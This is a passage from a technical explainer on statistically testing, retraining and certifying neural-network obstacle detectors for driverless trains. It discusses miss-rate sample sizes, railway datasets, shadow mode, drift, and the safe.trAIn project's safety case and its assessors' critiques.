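A detector also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 0.5% of obstacles meets a 1% target but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

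These figures are for one overall miss rate. If a developer claims a 1% miss rate for each of the 65,536 combinations of conditions in the earlier example, testers need 299 encounters in each, or almost 20 million in total.

### Too rare and too alike

One test train will never meet enough obstacles. A large fleet could meet 299 in months, but it would have to run with drivers because nobody has yet approved the detector. For the stricter targets, even a fleet would take years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the network.

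A set of recordings can contain far more labels than separate encounters with people. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) presents recordings made for DB InfraGO, Germany's main rail infrastructure company, with about 1.45 million labels for people. The recordings consist of only 263 sequences averaging 20 seconds, and the same person appears in image after image and on several sensors. Even if every sequence contained one dangerous encounter, there would be fewer than 299 such encounters.

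Repeated images of the same person add little evidence because the network tends to make the same mistake in all of them. If the errors in these images have a correlation of 0.5, then 100 of them provide about as much information on the miss rate as two independent images.

Choosing test images that look different does not guarantee that they are independent. Peleska and colleagues consider this the crucial problem with plain random testing. A network may sort images differently from a person. For example, a cow in a meadow and a car on a crossing may look unrelated to a tester, while the network responds to both for the same reason.

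The encounters must also be representative of the railway, as Wiesbrock argues. Detecting all 299 of 299 adults standing in sunshine is no evidence that the system will detect children at dusk.

### Grouping images by how the network treats them

Peleska and colleagues first calculate how many images plain random testing would require. To estimate a miss rate of about 4% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence, they need at least 367,702 independent images of obstacles. The number is large because they want a precise estimate, whereas 299 encounters are only enough to show that a rate lies below a limit.

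They prefer a second method, which uses the network's internal structure to show that the tests have reached all the ways in which it can fail:

1. An algorithm analyses the trained network and sorts images into classes. Two images are in the same class if a chain of intermediate images connects them and the network's answer stays the same along the whole chain.
2. Developers compare each class with the labels to see whether its images are correct results, misses or false alarms.
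3. Testers draw random images in batches. Each batch must be large enough to include at least one image from every known class.
4. They count the misses in each batch, add an allowance for classes that nobody has found, and calculate an upper limit from how much the batches vary. To be cautious, they treat every image in an undiscovered class as a miss.

If an image falls into a new class during testing, the testers enlarge the batches and continue.

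The batch size comes from the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy, on average, to get every card in a set. For six equally common cards the answer is 14.7 packets, and much of that goes on the last card or two. For classes with different probabilities *pᵢ*, the expected number of draws is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

Peleska and colleagues work through an example with ten types of obstacle, of which at most two appear together, giving 55 possible combinations. They assume three classes of misses and three of false alarms for each combination, which makes 330 error classes. They assume that 2% of all images are misses and 2% are false alarms, so each error class contains about one image in 8,250. Reaching every class takes 52,617 random images on average.

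Because 52,617 images is only the average needed to cover every class, more than two in five batches of that size would still lack at least one. In the group's simulations, batches of 90,000 always covered every class. The group considers such simulations more useful than the coupon-collector formula. In the example, five batches of 90,000, or 450,000 images, give an upper limit of about 2.1% for the miss rate.

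The same simulations put an upper limit on how common an undiscovered class could be. A class containing one image in 10,000 appeared in every batch. A class containing one in 100,000 was absent from one of the five batches, and the group takes this as the largest share that an undiscovered class could plausibly have. The simpler formula supports this limit, since it gives a class of that size only about a 1% chance of being absent from all 450,000 images.

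### What the class method assumes

Peleska and colleagues make clear that the numbers of classes and their probabilities are invented, and the amount of testing needed depends heavily on them. If each combination of obstacles had 300 classes of misses and 300 of false alarms instead of three of each, the number of images needed on average to reach every class would rise from about 53,000 to about nine million. Nobody knows yet how many classes a real obstacle detector has.

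The argument about undiscovered classes also holds only if testers draw images at random from everything a train will meet. If the collection has no images of wildfire smoke, no batch drawn from it will include smoke, however large the batch. Wiesbrock objects that the method assumes the training and validation data are complete and representative, so it cannot reveal gaps or bias in them. He also doubts that this way of dividing up images will work for more complex recognition systems.

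The 2% miss rate in the example is a share of all images. Half of the images contain no obstacle, so the miss rate among images that show one is 4%. This hardly affects the calculation for the group's six-channel freight train, which already allows 4% per channel, but it would matter to a developer who has to meet a 1% target. The method also measures misses per image, so a developer would still have to convert the result into misses per encounter.

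The method gives testers a reason to stop that takes account of the network itself, unlike code coverage or a count of failure-free encounters.

### Public recordings

In 2023, Peleska and colleagues knew of no public collection of real obstacles on railways. More material exists now, but much of it serves other purposes. The sizes below come from Diotallevi and colleagues and from *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* by Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026). A multi-sensor frame combines data from several sensors at one moment.

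| Dataset | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | Views from the cab in 38 countries | 8,500 images |
| FRSign | French signals | 105,352 images |
| OSDaR23 | Cameras, infrared, lidar and radar | 1,534 multi-sensor frames in 45 sequences |
| RailGoerl24 | Staged scenes with people and bicycles at one test centre | 12,205 images |
| OSDaR26 | Successor to OSDaR23, with more and longer sequences | 15,646 multi-sensor frames |
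| RAIL-BENCH, objects and rails | Images picked by hand from several sources | 2,500 images |
| DB InfraGO dataset | Cameras, infrared, lidar and radar, available on request | 88 minutes in 263 sequences |

Bätz and colleagues warn that the largest number in the table is misleading because many FRSign images are nearly identical. They chose their own images by hand for variety and used different places for the training, validation and test sets, so that a network can't score well by memorizing a particular station. They also keep the labels for the 500 test images secret. These choices make RAIL-BENCH good for comparing detectors, but hand-picked images do not show how common each situation is in service, and 500 are too few to demonstrate a very low miss rate.

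Coverage of some groups is still thin. The DB InfraGO dataset has 225 wheelchair labels, all from one of its two recording vehicles. Each object is labelled again in every frame and on every sensor, so all 225 may belong to one person filmed for a few seconds. The same vehicle recorded OSDaR23, so a developer shouldn't treat the two datasets as independent evidence.

Labels for different sensors can also share errors. The labellers marked objects in the lidar data first, and software then transferred the marks to the camera, infrared and radar data. Staff checked and corrected the results, and DB InfraGO reviewed a random sample of about 5%. But if the lidar did not pick up a person and nobody noticed, that person is missing from the labels for every sensor, and a test using those labels counts a network that also misses the person as correct.

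### Staged obstacles

Staging encounters on a test track solves the problem that real ones are rare. Testers also know where the actor or dummy is, so they can measure the distance at which the detector responds. At 20 encounters a day, a crew needs 15 days for 299 encounters, 150 days for 2,995 and about six working years for 29,956.

A staged campaign can therefore provide enough runs for a 1% target, at least for one overall figure, and might provide enough for a 0.1% target. But staged runs tend to be similar, and 300 runs with the same four actors on the same track in the same week are not 300 independent encounters. Bätz and colleagues make this criticism of RailGoerl24, whose images all come from one location. To make the runs more independent, a crew has to change the site, season, clothing and time of day, and each change reduces the number of runs it can do in a day.

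### Simulated obstacles and the gap to reality

Software can add obstacles that nobody would put in front of a real train. *OSDaR-AR* (2026) inserts a virtual person, rock, fallen tree, cow, horse or Indian elephant into real recordings from two cameras and lidar. *SynRailObs* (2025) pastes objects cut from other datasets onto backgrounds from web videos, then adjusts the objects to match their surroundings. As far as its creators knew, it was the first dataset made specifically for detecting obstacles on railways. SynDRA contains 6,572 fully synthetic images.

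A large test set can lack variety. *OSDaR-AR* has 1,800 frames, but they come from putting each of six objects into the same three 100-frame sequences, so testing a network on all of them covers only three places.

A synthetic image can also differ from a real one in ways that people do not notice. A pasted person may have edges that are slightly too sharp, or lack the blur that a vibrating camera produces. If the network relies on such differences, it will detect the pasted person easily but may still miss a real one.

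There is no established figure for this gap in railway obstacle detection. In 2025, Zeller and Schnitzer knew of proposed ways to measure it, but of no publication that adequately showed the problem was under control. Their own project, safe.trAIn, had only a theoretical argument for dealing with it.

For the most direct measurement, testers would drive a train towards real actors, rebuild each encounter in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. They would have to compare the results pair by pair. The detector might miss three of 300 real people and three of 300 simulated ones. The miss rates would be equal, but if the simulated misses involved different people from the real ones, the simulator would be no use for finding the detector's weaknesses.

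The sample-size formula also applies to these pairs. The dangerous cases are those in which the detector succeeds in simulation but fails in reality. To show with 95% confidence that these make up less than 0.1% of encounters, testers need 2,995 pairs with no such cases. Simulation can then extend the tests to many more situations, but the developer must first stage thousands of real encounters, and the result may not hold for conditions the pairs did not include, such as fog.

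### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a detector runs on a train in ordinary service while the driver keeps control, so its mistakes harm nobody. It is exposed to real weather, dirt and vibration. Zeller and Schnitzer list shadow mode and test tracks as ways to deal with problems in operating data that laboratory tests do not reveal.

Shadow mode is very good for measuring false alarms, because the track is nearly always clear. To show with 95% confidence that a detector would cause no more than one unneeded stop in 5,000 hours, an operator needs about 15,000 hours with no unneeded stops. Three trains can collect that in a year, and a full year also covers the light conditions of every season.

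Misses are much harder to measure this way. Dangerous obstacles are rare, and somebody has to find them in the recordings. The easiest way is to search for moments when the driver braked or sounded the horn, but this leaves out every obstacle the driver failed to notice. The resulting sample contains too many people in bright jackets and too few in dark coats at night. A separate detector could suggest more cases for staff to review, though it may miss the same people the driver did.

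Developers can get some indirect evidence from people and objects that are not obstacles. A train passes thousands of people on platforms and thousands of signal posts whose positions are on the map, so developers can measure the distance at which the network first recognises each one. These measurements would quickly reveal a weak camera, but they would reveal less about how well the network detects people on the track, who may be crouching or lying down.

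Shadow mode also leaves the brakes untested. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, therefore plan field tests in two stages. The detector first runs in shadow mode, and it controls the train in further tests only after it has passed.

### Why retraining resets the results

Zeller and colleagues expect developers to update the network throughout a train's life, because staff may discover errors in service, the surroundings may change, or a new law may require additional tests. Conventional railway software changes only every few months or years because reassessment takes so long.

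When a programmer corrects a line of conventional code, an engineer can often trace which functions use that line and retest those. Retraining can change all the weights, and every image passes through them, so fixing one error can cause another in an unrelated scene. In the two-pixel toy detector, unit B responds to dark shapes on a bright background, and the detector reports a person when the score exceeds 0.5. Suppose the shadow of a mast on pale ballast gives pixel values of 0.3 and 0.9. The score is 0.6, so the detector raises a false alarm. Retraining removes the false alarm by cutting unit B's output weight from 1 to 0.6, which lowers the score to 0.36. But the same change lowers the score for a person in a dark coat on snow from 0.8 to 0.48, so the detector now misses them.

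An improved average can hide such losses. Suppose testers run the old and new versions of a network on the same 3,000 recorded encounters and get these invented results:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 2,958 | 12 |
| Old version misses | 18 | 12 |

The miss rate has fallen from 1% to 0.8%, but the new version misses 12 people the old one found. If most of the 12 are standing at tunnel exits, track workers there are worse off. The overall gain may also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, an improvement at least this large would still appear about 18% of the time.

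Running a new version on old test cases is called regression testing. It takes little effort for a detector because a computer can replay the recordings overnight. The old results are not evidence for the new version, but the recordings can be reused if the cameras and their mountings have not changed and nobody has used the recordings for training.

The last condition is hard to keep. When a test shows that the network misses crouching workers, the natural response is to add the images from that test to the training data. The new version will then pass the test, perhaps only because it has learned those images. The developer needs new recordings of crouching workers to find out, and should also keep one set of encounters hidden from the people who train the network.

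Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. Suppose a developer tests one version after another, each on 299 new encounters, and every version has a true miss rate of exactly 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. After fourteen versions, the chance that at least one has passed is over 50%. An assessor therefore needs to know about the failed versions as well as the successful one.

With the class method, the developer also has to repeat the test after retraining. Peleska and colleagues derive the classes from the trained network, so the developer has to calculate new ones, but can reuse the same images.

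Evidence survives better when the railway changes but the neural network stays the same. Testers can then keep the measured miss rate for each condition and recalculate only the total. Wiesbrock's statistical model of the operating conditions supports this kind of re-evaluation.

### The safe.trAIn process

Software companies that use machine learning often run development and operation as one continuous cycle, known as MLOps, so that data from users leads quickly to new releases. Zeller and colleagues adapted this for safe.trAIn by combining it with the railway life cycle in EN 50126 and the work on the safety case. Their process covers all twelve phases of that standard except manufacture and decommissioning, which they saw no need to change.

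An update prompted by a missed crouching worker would go through it roughly as follows:

1. Monitoring on the train records an unfamiliar situation. The train responds safely, for example by stopping, and the data go back to the developers.
2. The developers collect more images of crouching people, generate synthetic ones and check the labels for inconsistencies.
3. They retrain the network and test it on its own. If it falls short, they return to the data or change the network's design.
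4. They combine it with the conventional software and run the result through simulated journeys, using real and synthetic data.
5. They install it on the train's own type of computer with real sensors and repeat the tests.
6. The new version runs in shadow mode, then controls a train in field tests.
7. An independent assessor examines the updated safety case, and the operator puts the new version into service.

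An updated version can run in shadow mode alongside the approved version, which keeps control. Staff then need to review only the moments when the two disagree, which makes it manageable to check months of running. This review will not find obstacles that both versions miss.

The process sensibly orders the checks from cheapest to most expensive, but the last step is hard. In 2023, Zeller and colleagues listed two open questions: how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system, and how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data or operating conditions change. By 2025, the project had automated much of the pipeline. Zeller and Schnitzer report that it can produce many test results for the safety case without manual work, but experts still have to judge some of the measurements, and no pipeline can carry out a design review. Even if a developer can produce a new version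 in a week, the assessor may need longer to examine it.

### Drift

A network can also become less reliable even if its weights don't change. Data drift is a gradual change in the input, such as when bushes grow beside the line, a lens becomes scratched, or the railway replaces orange jackets with yellow ones. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input, for example if a new rule required trains to stop for an object that could previously be ignored. Of the two, the safe.trAIn project considered only data drift relevant to its train.

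A monitor can check for changes in the input, such as darker images, or for a decline in performance. A decline in performance matters more, but it is very hard to observe on a railway. If a train meets one dangerous obstacle every 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 trains meets about 500 a year. If the miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%, misses rise from about five a year to about ten. Even with no change in the miss rate, chance would produce ten or more in about 3% of years. The operator would have to wait a year for fairly good evidence, and each miss in that time might be a fatal accident.

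A lasting fall in the distance at which the network recognises mapped signal posts gives warning long before extra misses appear in the accident statistics. Monitoring this distance would not help with a change that affects only people, such as new clothing.

### When is an update a significant change?

Under the common safety method, the proposer has to decide whether a retrained detector is a significant change. The regulation does not mention retraining and sets no numerical threshold, and for a detector on a GoA4 train its general criteria point in different directions:

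| Criterion | Retrained detector at GoA4 |
|---|---|
| Consequences of failure | A miss can kill someone, and no driver is there to prevent it. |
| Novelty | High for the first update, lower once the company has experience. |
| Complexity | High, since nobody can trace the effects of the new weights. |
| Monitoring | False alarms show up quickly, but misses do not. |
| Reversibility | Good, because staff can reload the old weights. |
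| Earlier changes | Many small updates can add up to a large one. |

On balance, a cautious proposer would treat retraining as a significant change. Going back to the old weights is easy, but that helps only after somebody has noticed that the new ones are worse. The case for treating retraining as significant is much weaker for a detector in shadow mode, which cannot affect the train.

Under the rail interoperability directive, an upgraded vehicle needs a new authorisation if, among other things, the work may adversely affect its overall level of safety. A supplier of hand-written software can often rule this out by showing which parts of the system a change does not affect. For a retrained network, the supplier must rely on tests, which require the same large number of encounters as before.

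Frequent updates are therefore unlikely at first. If each new version needs 2,995 fresh staged encounters, those tests alone will take the crew 150 days. An operator that discovers a weakness will probably keep the approved network and restrict its use in the meantime, for instance by slowing trains before tunnel exits in low sun. Such a rule can be implemented in conventional software, which engineers can check in the usual way.

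The German AutomatedTrain project has avoided the problem. It is developing driverless shunting at up to 40 km/h, without passengers and away from level crossings. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), an account from the country's rail digitalisation programme, the project planned no machine learning in safety-relevant functions, partly to simplify approval. Its detector compares sensor data with a digital map and does not classify objects. The train reacts the same way to anything on the track, whether a person or a cardboard box. After a stop, someone in the control centre has to decide what happens next.

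## How is the safety case put together?

A developer that uses a trained network produces thousands of test results, along with design documents, reviews and risk analyses. The assessor needs to know what each of these proves and whether together they show that the train is acceptably safe. EN 50129 specifies the main parts of a safety case but contains no ready-made argument for a trained network, so the developer has to construct one.

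The most detailed published example for a driverless regional train comes from the safe.trAIn project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025. It covers detecting people on the track and detecting objects heavy enough to endanger the passengers. In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on the project, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write that the partners wanted to show how a developer could build a safety case, not to produce a complete one.

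### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the detector recognises the track well enough in fog". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. If the report covers 500 foggy images, the developers have to explain why those images resemble fog on the line in question and why the detector's score on them is high enough. Under an international standard quoted in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), developers should also state their assumptions.

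Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so safety engineers often draw them. Goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, has a fixed shape for each element:

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The detector recognises the track well enough in bad weather. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately for rain, fog and snow. |
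| Context | Rounded rectangle | The operational design domain (ODD) for this line |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The train stops if visibility falls below 500 m. |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Records show no other kinds of bad weather on this line. |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Report on the tests with foggy images |

The diagram branches downwards from one top goal until every branch ends in evidence. A small diamond under a goal marks a branch that still needs work. An engineer can follow the notation correctly and still draw a diagram in which the evidence doesn't support the goal above it.

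For the whole train, the safe.trAIn partners kept the structure of EN 50129, which railway assessors know well. They added material on machine learning, the results of separate safety cases for the trained components, and a table of the steps needed in each phase of a network's life. The partners drew GSN diagrams for the trained components, with Fraunhofer IKS leading this work. Meller and colleagues acknowledge that such a case involves more uncertainty than a conventional one and has to use relative rather than absolute evidence.

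### The five pillars

The overall argument rests on five pillars:

| Pillar | What it should show | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| Development process | The developers covered everything that matters for safe behaviour. | Defined the ODD and worked through a list of 22 AI safety concerns |
| Unconventional redundancy | The system copes with errors in individual components. | Designed a system with dissimilar sensors and detectors, and analysed how its parts could fail |
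| Understanding of causes | The system gives the right results for the right reasons. | Examined what influenced the networks' answers |
| Testing | The system works in enough different situations. | Ran single components and the combined software on real and synthetic data |
| Monitoring in service | The system stays safe after approval. | Developed PROWL, the monitor for unfamiliar objects |

According to Zeller's 2025 keynote, the pillars can compensate for one another's weaknesses. For example, nobody can fully explain a network's decisions, so the operator has to monitor the network in service more strictly than conventional equipment.

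The work on causes shows how hard it is to obtain firm evidence for some of the pillars. One technique produces a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced a network's answer, and the team measured how far these pixels overlapped with the real track. Another technique uses sets of example pictures to test whether a network responds to a concept that people understand. The team tested "human on rail" and "vehicle on rail", which received identical scores. The keynote interprets this as a sign that the network was responding to something common to both sets, possibly just the rails. This is a useful warning for the developers, but the keynote also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting the scores or setting thresholds.

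### The list of 22 concerns

Schnitzer and colleagues define an AI safety concern as an underlying issue, specific to AI, that may make a system less safe. The project compiled its list from published research and adapted it to the train. Zeller and Schnitzer describe how the developers would answer each concern:

| Concerns | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | Evidence from the method by Weiß and colleagues |
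| Inadequate planning of performance requirements, insufficient documentation, untrustworthy data source, missing understanding of the data, poor model design | Reviews and documents |
| Inappropriate transparency to stakeholders | Records from the whole life cycle, and a manual explaining how the model reaches decisions |
| AI-related hardware issues | Tests on the target computer, including response time |
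| Discriminative bias in the data, inaccurate labels, insufficient representation, inappropriate splitting into training and test data | Measures of data quality |
| Over- or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analyses, explainability evaluations and robustness tests |
| Integration issues | Established practice for safety-critical software |
| Operational data issues | Test tracks or shadow mode |
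| Problems with synthetic data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | Not demonstrated |
| Concept drift | Ruled irrelevant |

Seventeen concerns therefore have a proposed answer, meaning that a suitable method exists for each. The published account does not give a passing result for all of them.

The partners implemented 20 metrics for this work. Fraunhofer IKS checked early on whether the available metrics covered safety performance, explainability and reliability, and whether some measured much the same thing. It found very few for explainability, so it looked for ways to fill that gap.

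To make a concern testable, the developers first break it down into sub-goals that fit the application. They then write verifiable requirements, each of which is either met or not met. Finally, they apply metrics and make improvements until every requirement is met.

For inaccurate labels, one sub-goal is a sound labelling process. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that one person may label only the metal rails while another includes the whole track bed, so the requirements include quality guidelines and a test of whether the labellers know them. Another sub-goal is to find out how much label errors affect the network's performance. Developers train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on labels with deliberate errors, then test both on the same accurately labelled images. The difference in their scores must stay below a threshold. A human inspector must also check more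 than *x*% of the labels.

Some requirements contain no measurement. To guard against poor model design, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that at least *n* independent experts approve the reasons for the design. They leave *x*, *n* and the thresholds open, so each project has to choose its own.

### From "robust enough" to a threshold for fog

Schnitzer and colleagues work out the robustness branch for the track detector, a network that marks the pixels showing the track. The system needs this result to decide whether a person is in the train's path. With fog added as an example of bad weather, the branch looks like this:

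```
Robustness is sufficient
├─ Deliberate attacks on the images are not a relevant threat
│    → written argument, approved by experts
├─ The detector copes with every adverse condition in the ODD
│    ├─ sensor noise
│    ├─ difficult light
│    ├─ dust, droplets or defects on the lens
│    ├─ bad weather
│    │    └─ fog → score on foggy images ≥ threshold for fog
│    ├─ partly hidden track
│    └─ geometric changes in the image
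└─ A search for unknown weaknesses has found none
     → score on images from that search ≥ threshold
```

The project excluded deliberate attacks because its risk analysis considered them extremely unlikely. The fog requirement takes four more steps.

1. **Define the fog.** Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5%. At a distance *d* and visibility *V*, the share of contrast left is about e^(−3d/V). If the ODD requires at least 500 m of visibility, an object keeps 30% of its contrast at 200 m and only 9% at 400 m.
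2. **Obtain foggy images.** Real ones are scarce, so Schnitzer and colleagues propose altering real images taken in other conditions. For fog, software could blend each pixel with grey, more strongly for distant objects.
3. **Choose a score.** They use intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track, divided by the number that either marks. Suppose the label marks 10,000 pixels. In fog the network marks 9,000, of which 8,700 are correct. The IoU is 8,700 / 10,300, or about 0.84.
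4. **Set the threshold.** With a threshold of 0.80 the network passes, and with 0.85 it fails. Schnitzer and colleagues give no number. They want a team of AI, safety and railway experts to set one that reflects how likely and how severe the condition is.

Only the final comparison is automatic. Experts decide which conditions to list, how dense the fog should be, whether the altered images are realistic, which score to use and how high it must be.

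A high intersection over union (IoU) score can hide a dangerous failure to detect distant track. On flat, straight track, the image area occupied by track beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance. If the nearest visible track is 10 m ahead, track beyond 200 m makes up only (10/200)², or 0.25%, of the track pixels. A network that missed all of it could therefore still have an IoU of 0.9975. A train travelling at 80 km/h needs almost 400 m to stop, so the network would pass the test despite missing the track over the second half of the braking distance. If the team notices this problem, it could score distant track separately.

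The altered images pose a further difficulty because they are synthetic data, and Schnitzer and colleagues accept that developers must justify using them. The proposed answer to the robustness concern therefore depends partly on resolving the concern about synthetic data, which has not yet been done.

### What the project could not demonstrate

The four unresolved concerns are at different stages:

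| Concern | What was available | What was missing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Proposed measures and a theoretical argument | A published method that adequately shows the gap is under control | No sufficient method |
| Unreliability in corner cases | Early monitors such as PROWL | A way to find the corner cases in the ODD, and reliable detection of unfamiliar scenes | No sufficient method |
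| Uncertainty | Software that combines some uncertainty values | Evidence that the uncertainties are under control, and a reliable monitor | Largely untried |
| Data drift | Methods in the research literature | An application to this train | Untried |

Schnitzer and colleagues propose two tests for the gap between synthetic and real data. The network should score about equally well on real and synthetic images, and the patterns of activity inside it should be similar for both. The second test is necessary because equal average scores may depend on which images the testers chose. Both tests again need thresholds.

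A detector's output may be uncertain because the image is too noisy for anyone to interpret, because the network has learned too little about such scenes, or because the scene lies outside the domain. Zeller and Schnitzer state that the project did not address uncertainty, while Zeller reports in a keynote that the fusion software partly handled it. According to Meller and colleagues, this software combined the detectors' uncertainty about whether an object existed, what it was and where it was. Both accounts can be true if the software used these values but nobody showed that they were right. Testers could do so by collecting all the reports to which the system gave 90% confidence and checking that about 90% of them were correct.

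Zeller and Schnitzer ruled out concept drift because they assumed that obstacles, such as people, will not change significantly during the train's life. But new kinds of obstacle would mainly cause data drift. Concept drift could occur even if obstacles stayed the same, for example through a new rule on when trains must stop. The project may still have been right to consider concept drift unlikely.

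### How the assessors responded

Two German assessment companies, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD, reviewed the example safety case. Both were partners in the project, so this was not the kind of independent assessment needed for approval, but they were still quite critical.

In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, Röhrig (2025) reports for TÜV Rheinland that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects. The developers had not fully shown that their measures worked, possibly because they lacked time and data. Missing test data delayed the whole project, and the assessors received the final safety case only near the end. Röhrig specifically criticizes the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds and the highly subjective interpretation of saliency maps, and questions whether the tests were representative and statistically significant.

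The redundancy pillar was weak too. The partners built prototype detectors and fusion software, but Röhrig found that they had considered dissimilar channels without implementing them. It was also unclear whether the combined system performed better than its parts. In initial tests, the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use.

In *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, TÜV NORD similarly reports that the system did not achieve the required detection range of 600 m, and considers the evidence less mature than for conventional software. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a train could stop within 600 m from just under 100 km/h.

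Both companies noticed that the project had not examined the software tools used for training. In ordinary programming, an engineer can often find a tool's mistake by checking the program. Training tools produce the network's behaviour from examples, so a mistake in a tool can change that behaviour in ways that are much harder to spot. Röhrig wants future safety cases to include evidence that these tools are suitable.

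The reviewers also had to adapt the format of the technical safety report. Under EN 50129, section 2 of the report covers correct operation and section 3 covers the effects of faults. A trained network can fail without a fault, so neither section quite fits such failures. The project added a "Section 2½" for the uncertainties in the system's behaviour. It covers dangerous errors that testers have found but developers cannot remove without causing side effects elsewhere. A developer can use this section to state openly what remains wrong, but an assessor still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

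Both companies consider the overall approach promising and say developers need to apply it more thoroughly. This seems a little optimistic, because more thorough work may deal with data drift but will not by itself provide the missing method for corner cases.

They also expect the assessor's job to change. Conventional assessment mostly checks compliance with rules, while assessing a trained network depends more on individual expert judgement, so two competent assessors could well disagree about the same detector. Röhrig sees no simple way to transfer the project's argument to other applications, so each new system will need its own.

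### Two other ways to organise the argument

The University of York's AMLAS process (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has stages covering a trained component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) pattern that developers fill in for their own application.

For fog, a developer using AMLAS would start from the hazard of hitting a person, work out how far ahead the network must recognise the track, and then derive requirements for the training images and tests. This links each score to the hazard more clearly than a list of typical AI problems does. But Zeller and Schnitzer point out that AMLAS is generic and assumes no particular weaknesses of AI, so nothing in the pattern specifically prompts a team to check whether artificial fog looks real.

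The two approaches work together, and safe.trAIn based part of its development process on AMLAS. But AMLAS doesn't set thresholds either. KANBrief (2022), a German newsletter on occupational safety and standards, notes that AMLAS does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system.

Railenium, a French railway research institute, divides the work by the size of the system. Thomas and Conrad describe its three levels, which might apply to fog as follows:

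| Level | Possible safety measure for fog |
|---|---|
| Whole train | The train slows down as visibility falls. |
| Systems that use machine learning, such as perception | Radar supplements the cameras. |
| Trained software component | The track detector meets its threshold on foggy images. |

This division into levels helps prevent people from mistaking a good component score for proof that the train is safe. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence when its effect on the whole system is unclear. The levels do not show that effect, but they make the need for an argument connecting them harder to overlook.

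### Does answering every concern show that a system is safe?

The argument from the list has roughly this form:

1. The list contains every important way in which AI could make the system unsafe.
2. The sub-goals under each concern cover it completely.
3. The evidence meets every requirement, and the requirements are strict enough.
4. Therefore AI does not make the system unacceptably unsafe.

The most obvious objection is to the first premise. Zeller and Schnitzer say that such lists do not claim to be complete, and they recommend adding concerns specific to the application. For example, none of the 22 headings mentions errors in the training tools, and the assessors' comments show that both companies consider this an important gap.

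The second premise has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Schnitzer and colleagues admit that information may be lost when developers break a concern down. In the fog example, "copes with fog" became an average score in which distant track hardly counts.

One reply is that no hazard analysis is ever complete, and the EU's common safety method requires an analysis to cover only reasonably foreseeable hazards. Zeller and Schnitzer also compare their list with established methods of identifying hazards. This is a fair answer to a demand for certainty, but conventional railway hazard lists draw on decades of accidents and operating experience, and nobody has comparable experience with trained detectors on driverless trains.

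Another reply is that the other pillars can catch what the list omits. Testers might discover the effect of a tool error without having listed its cause, and a monitor might stop the train in an unfamiliar scene. This is true of testing if the tests are large and realistic enough. It is less convincing for monitoring, because the project could not demonstrate a reliable monitor. Searching for unknown weaknesses also helps, though finding none may mean that the search covered the wrong places.

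Even a complete list of concerns would not show that the system meets its safety target. Schnitzer and colleagues state that dealing with every concern does not give an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. A detector could have accurate labels, a well-documented design and good robustness scores, and still miss 3% of people on the track. Developers have to test the whole system on enough realistic encounters to show that it meets the 1% target. The list supports such a test by giving reasons to trust the data and pointing to likely weaknesses.

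### Stating confidence in the argument

Most claims in such a safety case are uncertain. Thomas and Conrad therefore recommend estimating the uncertainty in each part of the argument and managing it explicitly. This would help an assessor judge how much to rely on the whole argument, and help developers decide where another test or a different design would help most. They suggest writing the safety case while developing the system so that it can influence these decisions.

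A simple calculation shows why confidence in individual claims can mislead. Suppose an argument needs all of 22 claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the assessor should be only

0.95²² ≈ 32%

confident that all 22 are true. With 99% confidence in each claim, the result is 80%. If the doubts have a common cause, such as poor test images, confidence in the whole argument may be higher than this calculation suggests, but one discovery could then undermine many claims at once.

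A single percentage also does not distinguish weak evidence from conflicting evidence. Some researchers therefore use Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides confidence into support for a claim, support for its opposite and an undecided remainder. An assessor might assign 70%, 10% and 20% to these for the claim about fog. More test drives in real fog could reduce the undecided share, but if 30% were against the claim, the detector may need to be changed.

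Supporting the same conclusion with two independent arguments can also increase confidence in it. KANBrief describes a proposal from the German project ExamAI to test AI systems this way. As with redundant detectors, this helps only if the two arguments do not share a weakness, such as relying on the same unrealistic fog images.

Experts still supply any figures for confidence. If the team that chose the threshold for fog also estimates its own confidence in that threshold, the percentage may only restate the original judgement as a number. A better check would be to record such estimates before new tests and compare them with the results. If claims that experts rated at 90% turned out to be wrong a third of the time, an assessor would have reason to discount their other estimates.

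## What have trials and approvals shown so far?

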